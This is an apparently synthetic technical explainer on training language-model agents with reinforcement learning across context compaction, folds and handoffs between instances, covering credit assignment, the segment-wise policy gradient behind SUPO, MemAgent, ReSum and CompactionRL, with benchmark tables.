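# Reinforcement learning across context summaries and handoffs between AI instances

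## How long tasks are split across context windows, and how reinforcement learning assigns reward

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly writing a command and reading the result after a program runs it. Some tasks, such as building a large application, produce far more text than a model can take in at once. Developers split these tasks into stretches and pass a summary or written note from each stretch to the next. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on these chains of stretches with reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more likely when good results follow them. In this training, an early summary can receive credit for a result that comes several summaries later.

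### Tokens and the context window

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one, and writes one token at a time. Its weights and its context determine the probabilities of the next token. The weights are numbers fixed by earlier training. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the context as the set of tokens the model receives when it generates. The context window is the largest context a model can take, and text outside it has no effect on the next token.

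An agent's context fills up because each step of the standard loop adds to it and removes nothing. Before each step, the context contains the system prompt and the task instruction, then every response the model has given so far, each followed by what the environment returned, such as the text of a file or the output of a test (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026, *RECAP*). In the simplest arrangement, known as ReAct, the harness (the software that runs the model's tools and assembles its context) keeps all of this word for word. In the version that *ACM* (2026) uses as a baseline, an attempt ends when the model gives a final answer or the context reaches 128,000 tokens.

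The size of the context window limits what an agent can finish. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a 36-billion-parameter model, before training it further themselves, with a window of about 32,000 tokens and with one ten times as large. It solved 43.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with the small window and 55.2% with the large one. But larger windows require more computation, because a transformer, the architecture behind these models, relates every token to every other, so $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs. Models also recall information less accurately as the context grows. Anthropic calls this effect context rot and describes it as gradual. Its engineers expect it to affect windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

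### Compaction, folds and handoffs

An instance is one run of a model inside one context window, so a new window starts a new instance even when the weights are the same. A boundary is the point where one context ends and another begins. A segment is the work done inside one window, and a relay is the whole chain of segments from the start of a task to its result. The successor is the instance that carries on after a boundary.

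Suppose an agent has to repair an accounting program whose monthly report leaves out the last day of every month. It searches the code, reads a dozen files and finds the cause in `dates.py`, where a function stops one day early. Its first edit adds a day, which corrects January, but a leap-year test now fails. By then, its context window is nearly full.

In compaction, the model replaces the long history with a short summary and continues from there. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) triggers compaction when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain of a budget of 64,000 or 80,000. The harness then appends a fixed instruction to the history, asking the model that has been doing the task to summarize the original goal, completed actions, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps. The new context consists of the system prompt, a template containing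 the summary, and normally the last two steps verbatim. Jiang and colleagues also keep the task instruction verbatim, but keep only the last step. Over a long task, the context repeatedly grows to the trigger point and then shrinks, in the sawtooth pattern described in *The Complexity Trap* (2025).

In the accounting example, the successor would see the request, a paragraph about `dates.py` and the failing leap-year test, and the last command or two with their output. It would not see the text of the dozen files or the reasons for ruling out eleven of them, unless the summary mentions them. The edit survives because it is on disk, and a context boundary doesn't change the environment. This can mislead the successor if the summary omits the leap-year failure, because the edit will look finished.

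Li and colleagues measured how much the summary matters by using GLM-4.7-Flash to work on the task throughout and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was 49.0% with the least helpful summarizer, 50.5% when GLM-4.7-Flash wrote its own summaries, and 55.5% with the best summarizer. Attempts averaged only about one compaction each, so a single summary per task seems to account for most of the difference.

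In a fold, by contrast, the agent decides where to cut its context. Sun and colleagues give the model two extra tools, "branch" and "return". In the example, the main thread would open a branch to find where the program computes the end of a month, and all the searching and reading would happen inside that branch. When the agent has its answer, it calls "return" with a short message naming `dates.py` and the fault, and the harness removes every step between the two calls. The main thread continues with the request and all its earlier reasoning word for word, plus the message. If a second branch handled the edit, the leap-year failure would appear inside that branch, and the main thread would have a record of it only if the returned message included one.

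Sun and colleagues argue that a summary forced by a full window can interrupt reasoning at an arbitrary point, whereas a fold comes at the end of a sub-task, when the details are no longer needed. Their agent has a window of 32,768 tokens and may open up to ten branches, for a theoretical total of 327,680 tokens, but it may not open a branch inside a branch. Each branch starts with the main thread's context, whereas sub-agents, a related design in wide use, start with an empty window. Anthropic reports that a sub-agent may spend tens of thousands of tokens exploring and then return a summary of one or two thousand.

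In a handoff, the harness clears the window entirely and starts a fresh instance, which relies on a written note or stored memory. Before the window closes, the agent in the example would commit its edit and write a progress file, recording that it found the cause and made the edit, and that the next step is to fix the failing leap-year test. The new instance starts with its standing instructions and this file. It sees none of the earlier conversation, not even the last few steps, which compaction would have kept. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026), says that "every new context window is amnesia." He recommends keeping structure outside the window, including machine-readable feature lists, enforced tests, frequent commits and a script that gives every session a working program to start from.

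Compaction preserves more than a handoff, but an engineer at Anthropic gives one reason to choose a handoff. Some models began wrapping up their work early as they approached what they took to be their context limit, a habit he calls "context anxiety". In Claude Sonnet 4.5 the habit was so strong that compaction did not stop it, and only a clean context window did. Handoffs required more machinery and tokens and added delay, and the note had to contain everything the next instance needed. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so he dropped the handoffs and went back to automatic compaction. The two methods are similar in that the next instance depends on text that an earlier instance wrote, and Jiang and colleagues even prompt the model for a "handoff summary" when compacting.

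### How reinforcement learning assigns reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a language model, the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, with weights $\theta$. The state $s_t$ is the context, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, though the whole response can also be treated as a single action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded for training. A reward is a number that scores the rollout. In coding tasks it is commonly 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail.

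When rewards arrive at different times, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later ones count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.37 for an action taken a hundred steps earlier. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that training for language models usually sets $\gamma = 1$, which treats all the tokens of a response as parts of one action. This choice has a large effect in a relay, because the final result then counts in full for the earliest token of the first segment, whereas any lower $\gamma$ shrinks it with every step in between.

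The algorithm has to turn rewards into changes in the weights, and the policy gradient is the standard way to do it. The probability of a rollout $\tau$ is a long product: the probability of the starting state, then of each action given the state, then of each reply from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the environment's replies do not depend on $\theta$, so their terms vanish from the gradient, and what remains is

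$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $R(\tau)$ the total reward of the rollout. In practice the trainer runs many rollouts and raises the probability of each token in them in proportion to the reward. The formula requires no account of how a token helped. Every token in a successful rollout gets the same push, pointless commands included, and only the average over many rollouts separates what helped from what was merely present. Deciding how much each earlier output contributed to a later result is the problem of credit assignment.

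Raw rewards make for a noisy signal, so trainers subtract a baseline, roughly the reward to be expected from that state. On average this leaves the gradient unchanged, and it reduces the noise a good deal. The remainder is the advantage, which measures how much better an output turned out than expected:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward from a state and $Q$ is the expected reward after taking a particular action in that state. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The two algorithms used in most of the work on relays differ in how they estimate the advantage.

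*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO, which trains a critic network to predict the expected reward from each state. Each token can get its own advantage, calculated by comparing the critic's prediction with the rewards that followed and its predictions for later states. PPO also clips its objective so that an update gains nothing from changing an output's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%.

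GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no critic, so it avoids the need for a second network, which is typically as large as the policy model according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It samples several attempts at the same task and calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the accounting bug pass the tests, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

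When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. The quality of the advantage estimate also depends on group size and how much the rewards vary, according to *OR Else* (2026). A more important problem for relays is that GRPO in its usual form gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. A clear, complete summary in an attempt that later failed for an unrelated reason gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that caused the failure.

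### Compaction at use and compaction in training

A developer can add compaction to a finished model without further training. *ACM* describes one such wrapper, ReSum, in which a separate model condenses the history into a paragraph when the context nears a set budget, and the agent continues from that paragraph. Alternatively, a developer can include the context boundaries in the rollouts used to train the model. *ACM* contrasts ReSum with SUPO, a training method whose objective covers the summarized rollouts, so the model learns to act on summaries instead of the full record.

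Li and colleagues compared these options for two models on a random sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Training | Compaction during evaluation | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Off | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| Before reinforcement learning | On | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | Off | 52.5 | 58.3 |
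| Reinforcement learning without compaction | On | 48.2 | 62.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with compaction | On | 56.0 | 66.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning helped the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, only when the work stayed in one context window. When both used compaction, the trained model scored below the untrained one. A likely explanation is that the model had learned habits suited to a full record and had never continued from a summary during training. The larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, showed no such drop and gained 4.2 points from compaction. Both models did best when training included compaction. In that training, Li and colleagues also used the final result to train the summaries.

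That last arrangement uses a relay reward, which is computed from the relay's final result and used to train every segment. Unlike in ordinary training on single windows, what happens after an instance's window closes affects how the trainer scores its outputs. The incentivized episode, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for the span of time over which training rewards or penalizes an output's consequences, therefore includes the work of successors. An instance that writes a good summary gets credit for a repair made after its window closes. It remains an open question whether such training makes an instance value what its successors achieve or only makes it good at writing notes.

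## Rewarding every segment for the final result

A trainer can train summaries on the relay's final result without a separate mechanism. The model writes a summary one token at a time, just as it writes a shell command, and the trainer can record each token's probability. The summary is therefore another action in the rollout, and the final reward raises or lowers its probability along with that of every other output in the relay.

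The reward is also the only training signal that can cross a boundary. Inside a neural network, training uses gradients, which measure how a small change in an early number alters a later one. Gradients can't pass through a summary, because the successor reads whole tokens, and a token can't change by a small amount. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) gives this as the reason for training a summarizer with reinforcement learning.

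### An example with two instances

In the accounting program example, one instance finds the fault in `dates.py`, edits the file, runs out of context and writes notes for its successor. Careful notes mention the failing leap-year test, and careless notes leave it out. At the start of training, the instance writes each kind half the time. The successor finishes the repair with probability 0.6 after careful notes and 0.3 after careless ones.

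The average success rate is 0.45, so careful notes have an advantage of +0.15 and careless notes an advantage of −0.15. Let $p$ be the probability of careful notes, and suppose that training can change it through a single number $\theta$, the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p = 0.5$. As $\theta$ rises, the log-probability of careful notes rises at the rate $1-p$, and that of careless notes falls at the rate $p$. Both rates are 0.5 here. The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by its rate and averages over the two kinds of notes:

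$$0.5 \times (+0.15) \times (+0.5) \;+\; 0.5 \times (-0.15) \times (-0.5) = 0.075$$

Differentiating the expected reward directly gives the same number. The expected reward is $0.3 + 0.3p$, and $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p) = 0.25$, so the slope is $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$. The slope is positive, so training makes careful notes more likely. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would raise $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.52.

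Now suppose the trainer scores the first instance only on its own work, meaning the state of the program when its window closes. The edit is the same whichever notes the instance writes, so the score is some number $c$ in both cases. Both advantages are zero, and so is the gradient:

$$0.5 \times c \times (+0.5) \;+\; 0.5 \times c \times (-0.5) = 0$$

This training would never improve the notes, however much they hurt the successor's work, and it could make them worse. If writing careful notes used tokens that the instance needed for its own work and lowered its score by 0.04, the gradient would be $0.25 \times (-0.04) = -0.01$, and careless notes would become more common.

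The relay reward gives the right direction only on average. A single relay ends in 0 or 1, and 40% of careful notes are followed by a failure, which leads training to make careful notes less likely. With ten relays, the standard error of the estimated gradient is 0.075, as large as the gradient. With a hundred it is about 0.024, small enough to show the direction fairly reliably. Real relays have many more choices and more boundaries, which add noise to the same final reward.

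### Why the gradient splits by segment

The example treats the notes as a single choice. In a real relay, the model makes thousands of choices across several windows, and no single window holds all the text. Lu, Sun and colleagues showed in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (2025) that a trainer can still calculate the gradient one window at a time, using a method they call SUPO (summarization augmented policy optimization).

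They treat the whole relay as one decision process and make compaction a rule of that process. Let $s_1$ be the initial prompt, $a_t$ the model's response at step $t$, $o_t$ the tool output that follows it, $v$ a fixed instruction to summarize, and $L$ a limit in tokens. The next context is

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (s_t, a_t, o_t) & \text{if this is shorter than } L \\ (s_t, a_t, o_t, v) & \text{if it has reached } L \\ (s_1, a_t) & \text{if } s_t \text{ already contains } v \end{cases}$$

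The second line triggers a summary, and the third resets the context to the initial prompt and that summary.

The derivation starts from the usual product for the probability of a rollout $\tau$ of $T$ steps, where $\mu$ covers the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ the responses and $\mathbb{P}$ the new contexts:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

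The expected reward $J$ is the sum over all rollouts of $P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. By the identity $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, its gradient is the average over rollouts of $R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$. As in an ordinary rollout, only the terms $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ in $\log P_\theta(\tau)$ depend on $\theta$. The harness erases the history at a boundary by a fixed rule, so this reset, like a tool returning the text of a file, contributes nothing to the gradient.

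What remains is a sum over all steps of the relay. Let $t_1, \dots, t_I$ be the steps at which the model writes a summary, and set $t_0 = 0$ and $t_{I+1} = T$. Grouping the same terms by segment gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{i=1}^{I+1} \; \sum_{t=t_{i-1}+1}^{t_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

The grouping alone is only bookkeeping. The useful fact is what $s_t$ contains. For a step in segment $i$, after the first segment, the context is

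$$s_t = (s_1,\; a_{t_{i-1}},\; a_{t_{i-1}+1},\, o_{t_{i-1}+1},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1},\, o_{t-1})$$

The context for $a_t$ consists of the initial prompt, the previous summary $a_{t_{i-1}}$, and the work done since. At the last step of the segment, the context ends with the instruction $v$. It includes nothing else from earlier segments, because the model did not have it when it wrote $a_t$. Each segment is therefore an ordinary training sample whose prompt is the task plus a summary, and existing training software can process it without loading the other segments.

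A summary appears twice in the full sum. It is an output of the segment that ends with it, where training adjusts its probability, and part of the input to the next segment, where training adjusts how the model acts on it. The reward $R(\tau)$ is the only factor the two segments share. When rewards arrive along the way, a trainer may ignore those that came before an action, since the action could not have affected them. Here the single reward comes after every action, so it applies in full to every token, including the first token of the first segment.

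The split involves no approximation: the segment gradients add up exactly to the gradient of the relay's expected reward. (The theorem as Lu and colleagues printed it in 2025 puts the summary's term inside the sum over turns, which would count it once per turn. An intermediate line of their proof counts it once, as above, and so does their later poster.)

### MemAgent: a memory that each instance overwrites

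An earlier system, described in *MEMAGENT* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, July 2025), shared the final reward in this way. It answers questions about documents far longer than the context window. The harness cuts the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. Each instance receives the question, the current memory and one chunk, and writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last chunk, a final instance receives only the question and the memory, and writes the answer.

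The window is about 8,000 tokens. It holds the chunk and up to 1,024 tokens each for the question, the memory and the output. Since the memory never grows, each chunk takes the same amount of computation, and the total rises in proportion to the document's length instead of its square.

For training, Yu and colleagues adapted DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and sampled 16 attempts at each question. Only the last conversation of an attempt contains an answer, which a rule-based check scores as 1 or 0. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

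$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})$$

and every token of every conversation in that attempt receives it. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each token in a correct attempt gets +0.75 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.25, including all the memories written along the way.

This is an unusually pure case of a relay reward. An instance in the middle of the document reads a chunk, rewrites at most 1,024 tokens and stops. Its output can't be scored on its own, so its training signal comes entirely from an answer that another instance writes later.

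Yu and colleagues trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on 32,768 questions with texts of roughly 30,000 tokens, then on 2,560 questions with texts of up to 60,000 tokens. They removed questions that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model could answer without any text, which were about half of the candidates. Otherwise, a model could have earned reward from what it already knew, whatever its memories contained.

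They then tested the models on 128 new questions, using documents of about 7,000 to 3.5 million tokens. The longest documents had about 700 chunks, compared with at most about 12 in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For comparison, it includes a 14-billion-parameter model with a million-token window, which received the whole text, and a retrieval system that gave an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model the eight best-matching articles from the text.

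| Method | 7K | 56K | 224K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 14B | 80.5 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| MemAgent, 7B | 81.3 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| Whole text in a 1M window, 14B | 60.2 | 57.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | n/a |
| Retrieval of eight articles, 14B | 78.1 | 81.3 | 78.1 | 74.2 | 64.8 |

MemAgent lost less than ten percentage points while the text became 500 times longer, whereas the performance of the model with the whole text in its window collapsed at much shorter lengths. The retrieval system came closer to MemAgent. It stayed within five points of the larger MemAgent model up to 896,000 tokens and was slightly ahead at 224,000. Much of MemAgent's lead over the long-window model therefore seems to come from not having to search a huge context, which a retrieval system also avoids. MemAgent's largest leads over retrieval were at the two greatest lengths, about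 nine points at 1.75 million tokens and six at 3.5 million.

Reinforcement learning mattered more than the memory procedure. When Yu and colleagues ran the procedure with a model that hadn't been trained this way, it beat models that read the text directly, but its accuracy still fell substantially as the documents grew. On LongBench-QA, a set of shorter and denser reading tasks, using the procedure without the training helped only slightly or made results worse.

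In one of their failure cases, the question was where a company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. By turn 60, the memory had filled up with irrelevant notes. At turn 289, the model found that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai and added this to the end of the full memory, but the memory limit cut it off at turn 290. The model cleaned up its memory at turn 317, which left room at turn 433 to record that Warrier had worked for Tata. By then the note about Mumbai was gone, and the model answered wrongly. If this had been a training attempt, the useful note at turn 289 would have received the same negative advantage as the irrelevant notes that pushed it out.

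### SUPO's training method and results

SUPO applies the same idea to agents that use tools, whose earlier segments work on the task as well as write summaries. For each task, it samples eight relays and calculates GRPO's normalized advantage from their final rewards. Every token in every segment of a relay then gets that relay's advantage. Later methods divide the credit between segments unequally.

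The group average can be computed by relay or by segment, and Lu and colleagues found that counting by relay gave better results. Suppose two of eight relays succeed with three segments each, and the other six fail with one segment each. Counting by relay gives an average reward of 0.25 and an advantage of +1.73 for a success. Counting by segment, 6 of the 12 rewards are 1, so the average rises to 0.5 and the advantage falls to +1. Lu and colleagues conjecture that counting by segment weakens the training signal from long successes, because each one raises the average it is compared against.

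They also mask any relay that runs out of steps or summaries before giving an answer, excluding it from the gradient. Such a relay scores 0, so training on it would make every token in it less likely, including those in good summaries. Long relays are the most likely to run out, so a model trained on these failures learns to stop early. When Lu and colleagues removed the mask, relays tended to finish inside a single window, and the success rate of those that still used a summary fell to zero during training. The drawback of the mask is that relays that waste their steps go unpunished.

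Lu and colleagues tested SUPO on two tasks in 2025. CodeGym is a synthetic environment where the agent solves a programming problem by calling supplied functions, often dozens of times, without writing code. BrowseComp-Plus asks hard research questions that the agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. The baseline was GRPO on ordinary rollouts, which must fit in one context window. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) published the work at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference as *Beyond the Context Window*, and the poster by Lu and colleagues adds results on SWE-bench Verified.

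| Task | Method | Window × segments | Before training | After training | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | GRPO | 32K × 1 | 32.0% | 44.5% | 52.1 |
| CodeGym | SUPO | 4K × 8 | 32.8% | 47.7% | 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GRPO | 64K × 1 | 28.0% | 39.0% | 6.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | SUPO, counting by segment | 64K × 3 | 31.0% | 49.0% | 17.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | SUPO, no mask | 64K × 3 | 31.0% | 44.0% | 10.7 |
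| BrowseComp-Plus | SUPO | 64K × 3 | 31.0% | 53.0% | 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GRPO | 32K × 1 | 43.6% | 48.0% | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | SUPO | 32K × 10 | 46.8% | 55.0% | 74.9 |

On CodeGym, both methods could use 32,000 tokens in total, so the comparison isolates the effect of working in small windows. SUPO's lead is about four problems out of 128, which could be chance. Still, the result shows that an agent with a 4,000-token window can do about as well as one with a window eight times as large.

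The lead on BrowseComp-Plus is larger, at 14 percentage points, but SUPO also had three times as much total context there. The scores before training partly separate the effect of summaries from the effect of training. Summaries alone gained the untrained model three points. Training then added 11 points without summaries and 22 with them, so most of the difference appeared during training. Part of it probably came from longer searches, since the number of tool calls fell during GRPO training, while SUPO made up to three times as many as GRPO.

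On SWE-bench Verified, SUPO's final score nearly matches the score of Sun and colleagues' untrained model with a window ten times as large. The GRPO baseline's starting score also matches the one Sun and colleagues measured with the small window, which suggests that the set-ups are similar. If so, training with summaries made up for a window one-tenth the size.

Lu and colleagues print sample summaries from before and after training. In one CodeGym problem, the agent compares pairs of students by height and counts the pairs that meet a condition. The untrained model's summary records a count of 28 but not which pairs the agent had compared, so a successor would have to work out again where to resume. The trained model's summary records a count of 41 and gives the next pair to compare, (5, 7). Working through the problem by hand also gives 41 at that point, although the summary misstates the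 last pair as (4, 6). In a BrowseComp-Plus example, both the untrained and the trained agent had found the article that contained the answer, but only the trained one mentioned it in its summary. Lu and colleagues chose these examples, so they illustrate the change but don't measure how common it is.

The trained model could also handle longer relays than it had trained on. During training on BrowseComp-Plus, it never wrote more than two summaries in one attempt. When Lu and colleagues allowed up to 23, enough for about 1.5 million tokens in total, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 60.0%, the highest of the methods they compared. An untrained model also improved when it could summarize, but its accuracy was lower. *Beyond the Context Window* keeps this test, and other researchers have since used SUPO as a baseline, including in *ContextPilot* (2026).

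### When another model writes the summary

ReSum is the wrapper described earlier, in which the working agent never writes its own summaries. Researchers at Alibaba and several universities released it in September 2025. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSum*, use a separate model of 30 billion parameters, which they trained to imitate more than 9,000 summaries by a larger one. (*ReSum* (2026), a later and different method with the same name, trains a model to summarize its own reasoning.)

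The final reward still trains every working segment. Another model grades the answer as right or wrong, and the trainer gives the resulting advantage to all segments of the relay. In the derivation, the summary now counts as one of the environment's replies instead of one of the model's actions. Its probability depends on the summarizer's weights, which are fixed, so its term drops out of the gradient. An early segment can then help its successor only through what it searches for, reads and concludes, because the summarizer selects what to pass on. The agent in the accounting example could no longer choose how carefully to write its notes, but it could still run the leap-year test so that the summarizer had a failure to report.

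Wu and colleagues trained agents of three sizes, each with a 32,000-token window, on only 1,000 questions. The fairest test of relay training compares two versions of an agent, one trained on ordinary rollouts in a single window and the other on relays. Both use summaries when answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of web research questions: GAIA, BrowseComp and a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

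| Agent | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Single window | 38.5 | 17.3 | 8.5 |
| 3B | Relays | 37.9 | 20.5 | 9.2 |
| 7B | Single window | 37.2 | 25.4 | 8.5 |
| 7B | Relays | 42.4 | 27.1 | 12.3 |
| 30B | Single window | 48.5 | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| 30B | Relays | 48.5 | 33.3 | 18.3 |

Relay training won seven of the nine comparisons, tied one and lost one, with an average gain of about 2.4 points. Learning to work with summaries gave a modest but fairly consistent benefit, even though the summaries themselves were not trained. Relay training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, because relays continue where single-window attempts would have stopped.

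In MEM1, published by Zijian Zhou and colleagues in 2025, the agent rewrites a compact state at every turn to merge in new observations, and the final reward trains the whole process. During training, however, MEM1 joins the full history into one long sequence and uses a mask to hide from each turn the text it could not see at the time. Lu and colleagues object that it is therefore unknown whether this training works on histories longer than a model can reliably handle. Splitting the gradient by segment avoids this limit.

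For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a MEM1 agent with GRPO, using the same 30-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp it scored 19.5%, slightly above ReSum's 18.3%, but used nearly three times as many tokens. It scored lower than ReSum on the Chinese questions (29.1% against 33.3%) and on GAIA (35.7% against 48.5%). Training collapsed for the smaller models because they could not keep up the constant rewriting.

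## Dividing credit between earlier and later segments

SUPO, MemAgent and ReSum give every token in a relay the same advantage. This moves each token's probability in the right direction when averaged over enough relays. But training runs sample only a few relays per task, and the training software does not always sum over segments as the derivation does. Both cause problems when relays differ in length.

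### What goes wrong when every segment gets the same reward

Once the trainer has cut the relays at their boundaries, a training batch contains segments of very different lengths. Suppose the software averages the loss within each segment and then across segments, and the batch holds two attempts at the accounting bug. One finishes in a single window and writes 12,000 tokens. The other compacts three times, producing four stretches of work of 6,000 tokens each and three summaries of 1,000 tokens each. If every stretch and every summary is a segment, the longer attempt supplies seven of the eight segments and gets 87.5% of the weight. A token in one of its summaries counts twelve times as much as a token in the short attempt, because each segment gets the same total weight and a summary has a twelfth as many tokens. The gradient derived for SUPO is a plain sum over tokens, so each token should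 count the same.

The other problem is that the training software now treats each segment as a complete attempt that ended in the final reward. An instance that spent its context window reading the wrong files therefore appears to have been as close to success as the successor that fixed the bug.

Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *Traverse*, ran into both problems with a 35-billion-parameter search agent. The agent chooses its own boundaries by calling a tool that writes a summary and clears the window. After learning from a stronger model's recorded attempts, it correctly answered 60.4% of 185 BrowseComp questions. Reinforcement learning with one shared advantage for all segments lowered this to 51.7%. The agent improved at first, but then it called the tool later and later until it had almost stopped using it, and more and more attempts ran out of context.

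Ma and colleagues then gave each segment of a relay with $K$ segments a weight of $1/K$, so that every relay counted the same. The score recovered only to 57.8%, still below the starting point. This time the agent erred in the opposite direction, clearing its window too early and repeating searches. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts at once, the reweighted version did worse than the plain one. Weighting relays equally was therefore not enough, and the remaining damage probably came from the credit itself.

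*AutoCompact* (2026) still uses the uniform rule. It trains a coding agent to decide when to compact, and the decision, the summary and the work afterwards all receive the attempt's single advantage. Jiang and colleagues consider the final reward too noisy for judging individual compactions, so they add a signal that scores each one directly.

### How CompactionRL cuts a relay into segments

Li and colleagues designed CompactionRL to correct both the weighting and the distance. It was released in July 2026 and has since been used in training the open model GLM-5.2. Compaction starts when fewer than 10,240 tokens of the window remain, the same number as the limit on a single response. The successor gets the system prompt, the summary and the last two steps, or fewer if two don't fit. A step is a response together with the tool output that followed it, so a cut never separates a command from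 its result. A relay may compact at most three times, so it has up to four windows, or 320,000 tokens in total for GLM-4.5-Air at 80,000 tokens per window.

The summarizing prompt tells the model not to repeat the steps that will be kept word for word. The template around the summary tells the successor to treat those steps as the authority on the latest state.

In training, each summary is its own segment. A relay with one compaction therefore has three segments: the work in the first window, the summary, and the work in the second window. (In SUPO, by contrast, a summary is the last output of the segment it closes.) Every segment receives the same final reward. Li and colleagues considered scoring the summaries separately but decided against it because a hand-made measure of quality could miss details the successor later needs.

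They also replaced GRPO with PPO. Counting by relay, as SUPO does, keeps GRPO's groups at a fixed size, but then no segment gets its own advantage. PPO's critic provides an advantage for every token, and PPO needs only one attempt per task. The critic starts as a copy of the model and trains for 50 steps before the policy changes. After that, it gets two updates for every policy update.

The weighting problem has a simple remedy. The trainer adds up the loss over all the tokens that the model wrote and divides by their number:

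$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(s,i) \in \mathcal{M}} \ell_{s,i}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of trained tokens in the batch and $\ell_{s,i}$ is PPO's clipped objective for token $i$ of segment $s$. The batch in the example above has 39,000 trained tokens. The short attempt gets 31% of the weight and the long one 69%, in proportion to their trained tokens, and a token in a summary counts as much as any other. Apart from a constant factor for the batch, this restores the sum in SUPO's gradient.

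### Scaling the advantage of early segments

PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Before the end of an attempt, $r_t$ is zero, so with $\gamma = 1$ the quantity $\delta_t$ is the rise or fall in the predicted chance of success. At the last token there is no next prediction, and the reward takes its place. The advantage of a token adds up this change and the later ones, each counting less than the one before:

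$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, a token gets credit only for the change in expected reward that comes with it. At $\lambda = 1$ (and $\gamma = 1$), the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. $\lambda$ therefore controls how much the estimate relies on the critic, which may be wrong, versus the final reward, which is noisy.

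If a trainer applies this formula to each segment separately, the final reward sits directly behind the last token of every segment, summaries included. Li and colleagues correct this by multiplying the advantages of a whole segment by one factor:

$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

$A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage computed inside segment $s$ alone, and $N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens that the relay produced after that segment. This number excludes tool outputs, since the model did not write them.

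In their runs, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the response length in tokens. For a 20,000-token response, $\lambda = 1 - 1/30{,}000$. The following table uses this value throughout for a hypothetical relay with one compaction.

| Segment | Trained tokens | Trained tokens after it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the first window | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0.37 |
| Summary | 2,000 | 28,000 | 0.39 |
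| Work in the second window | 28,000 | 0 | 1.00 |

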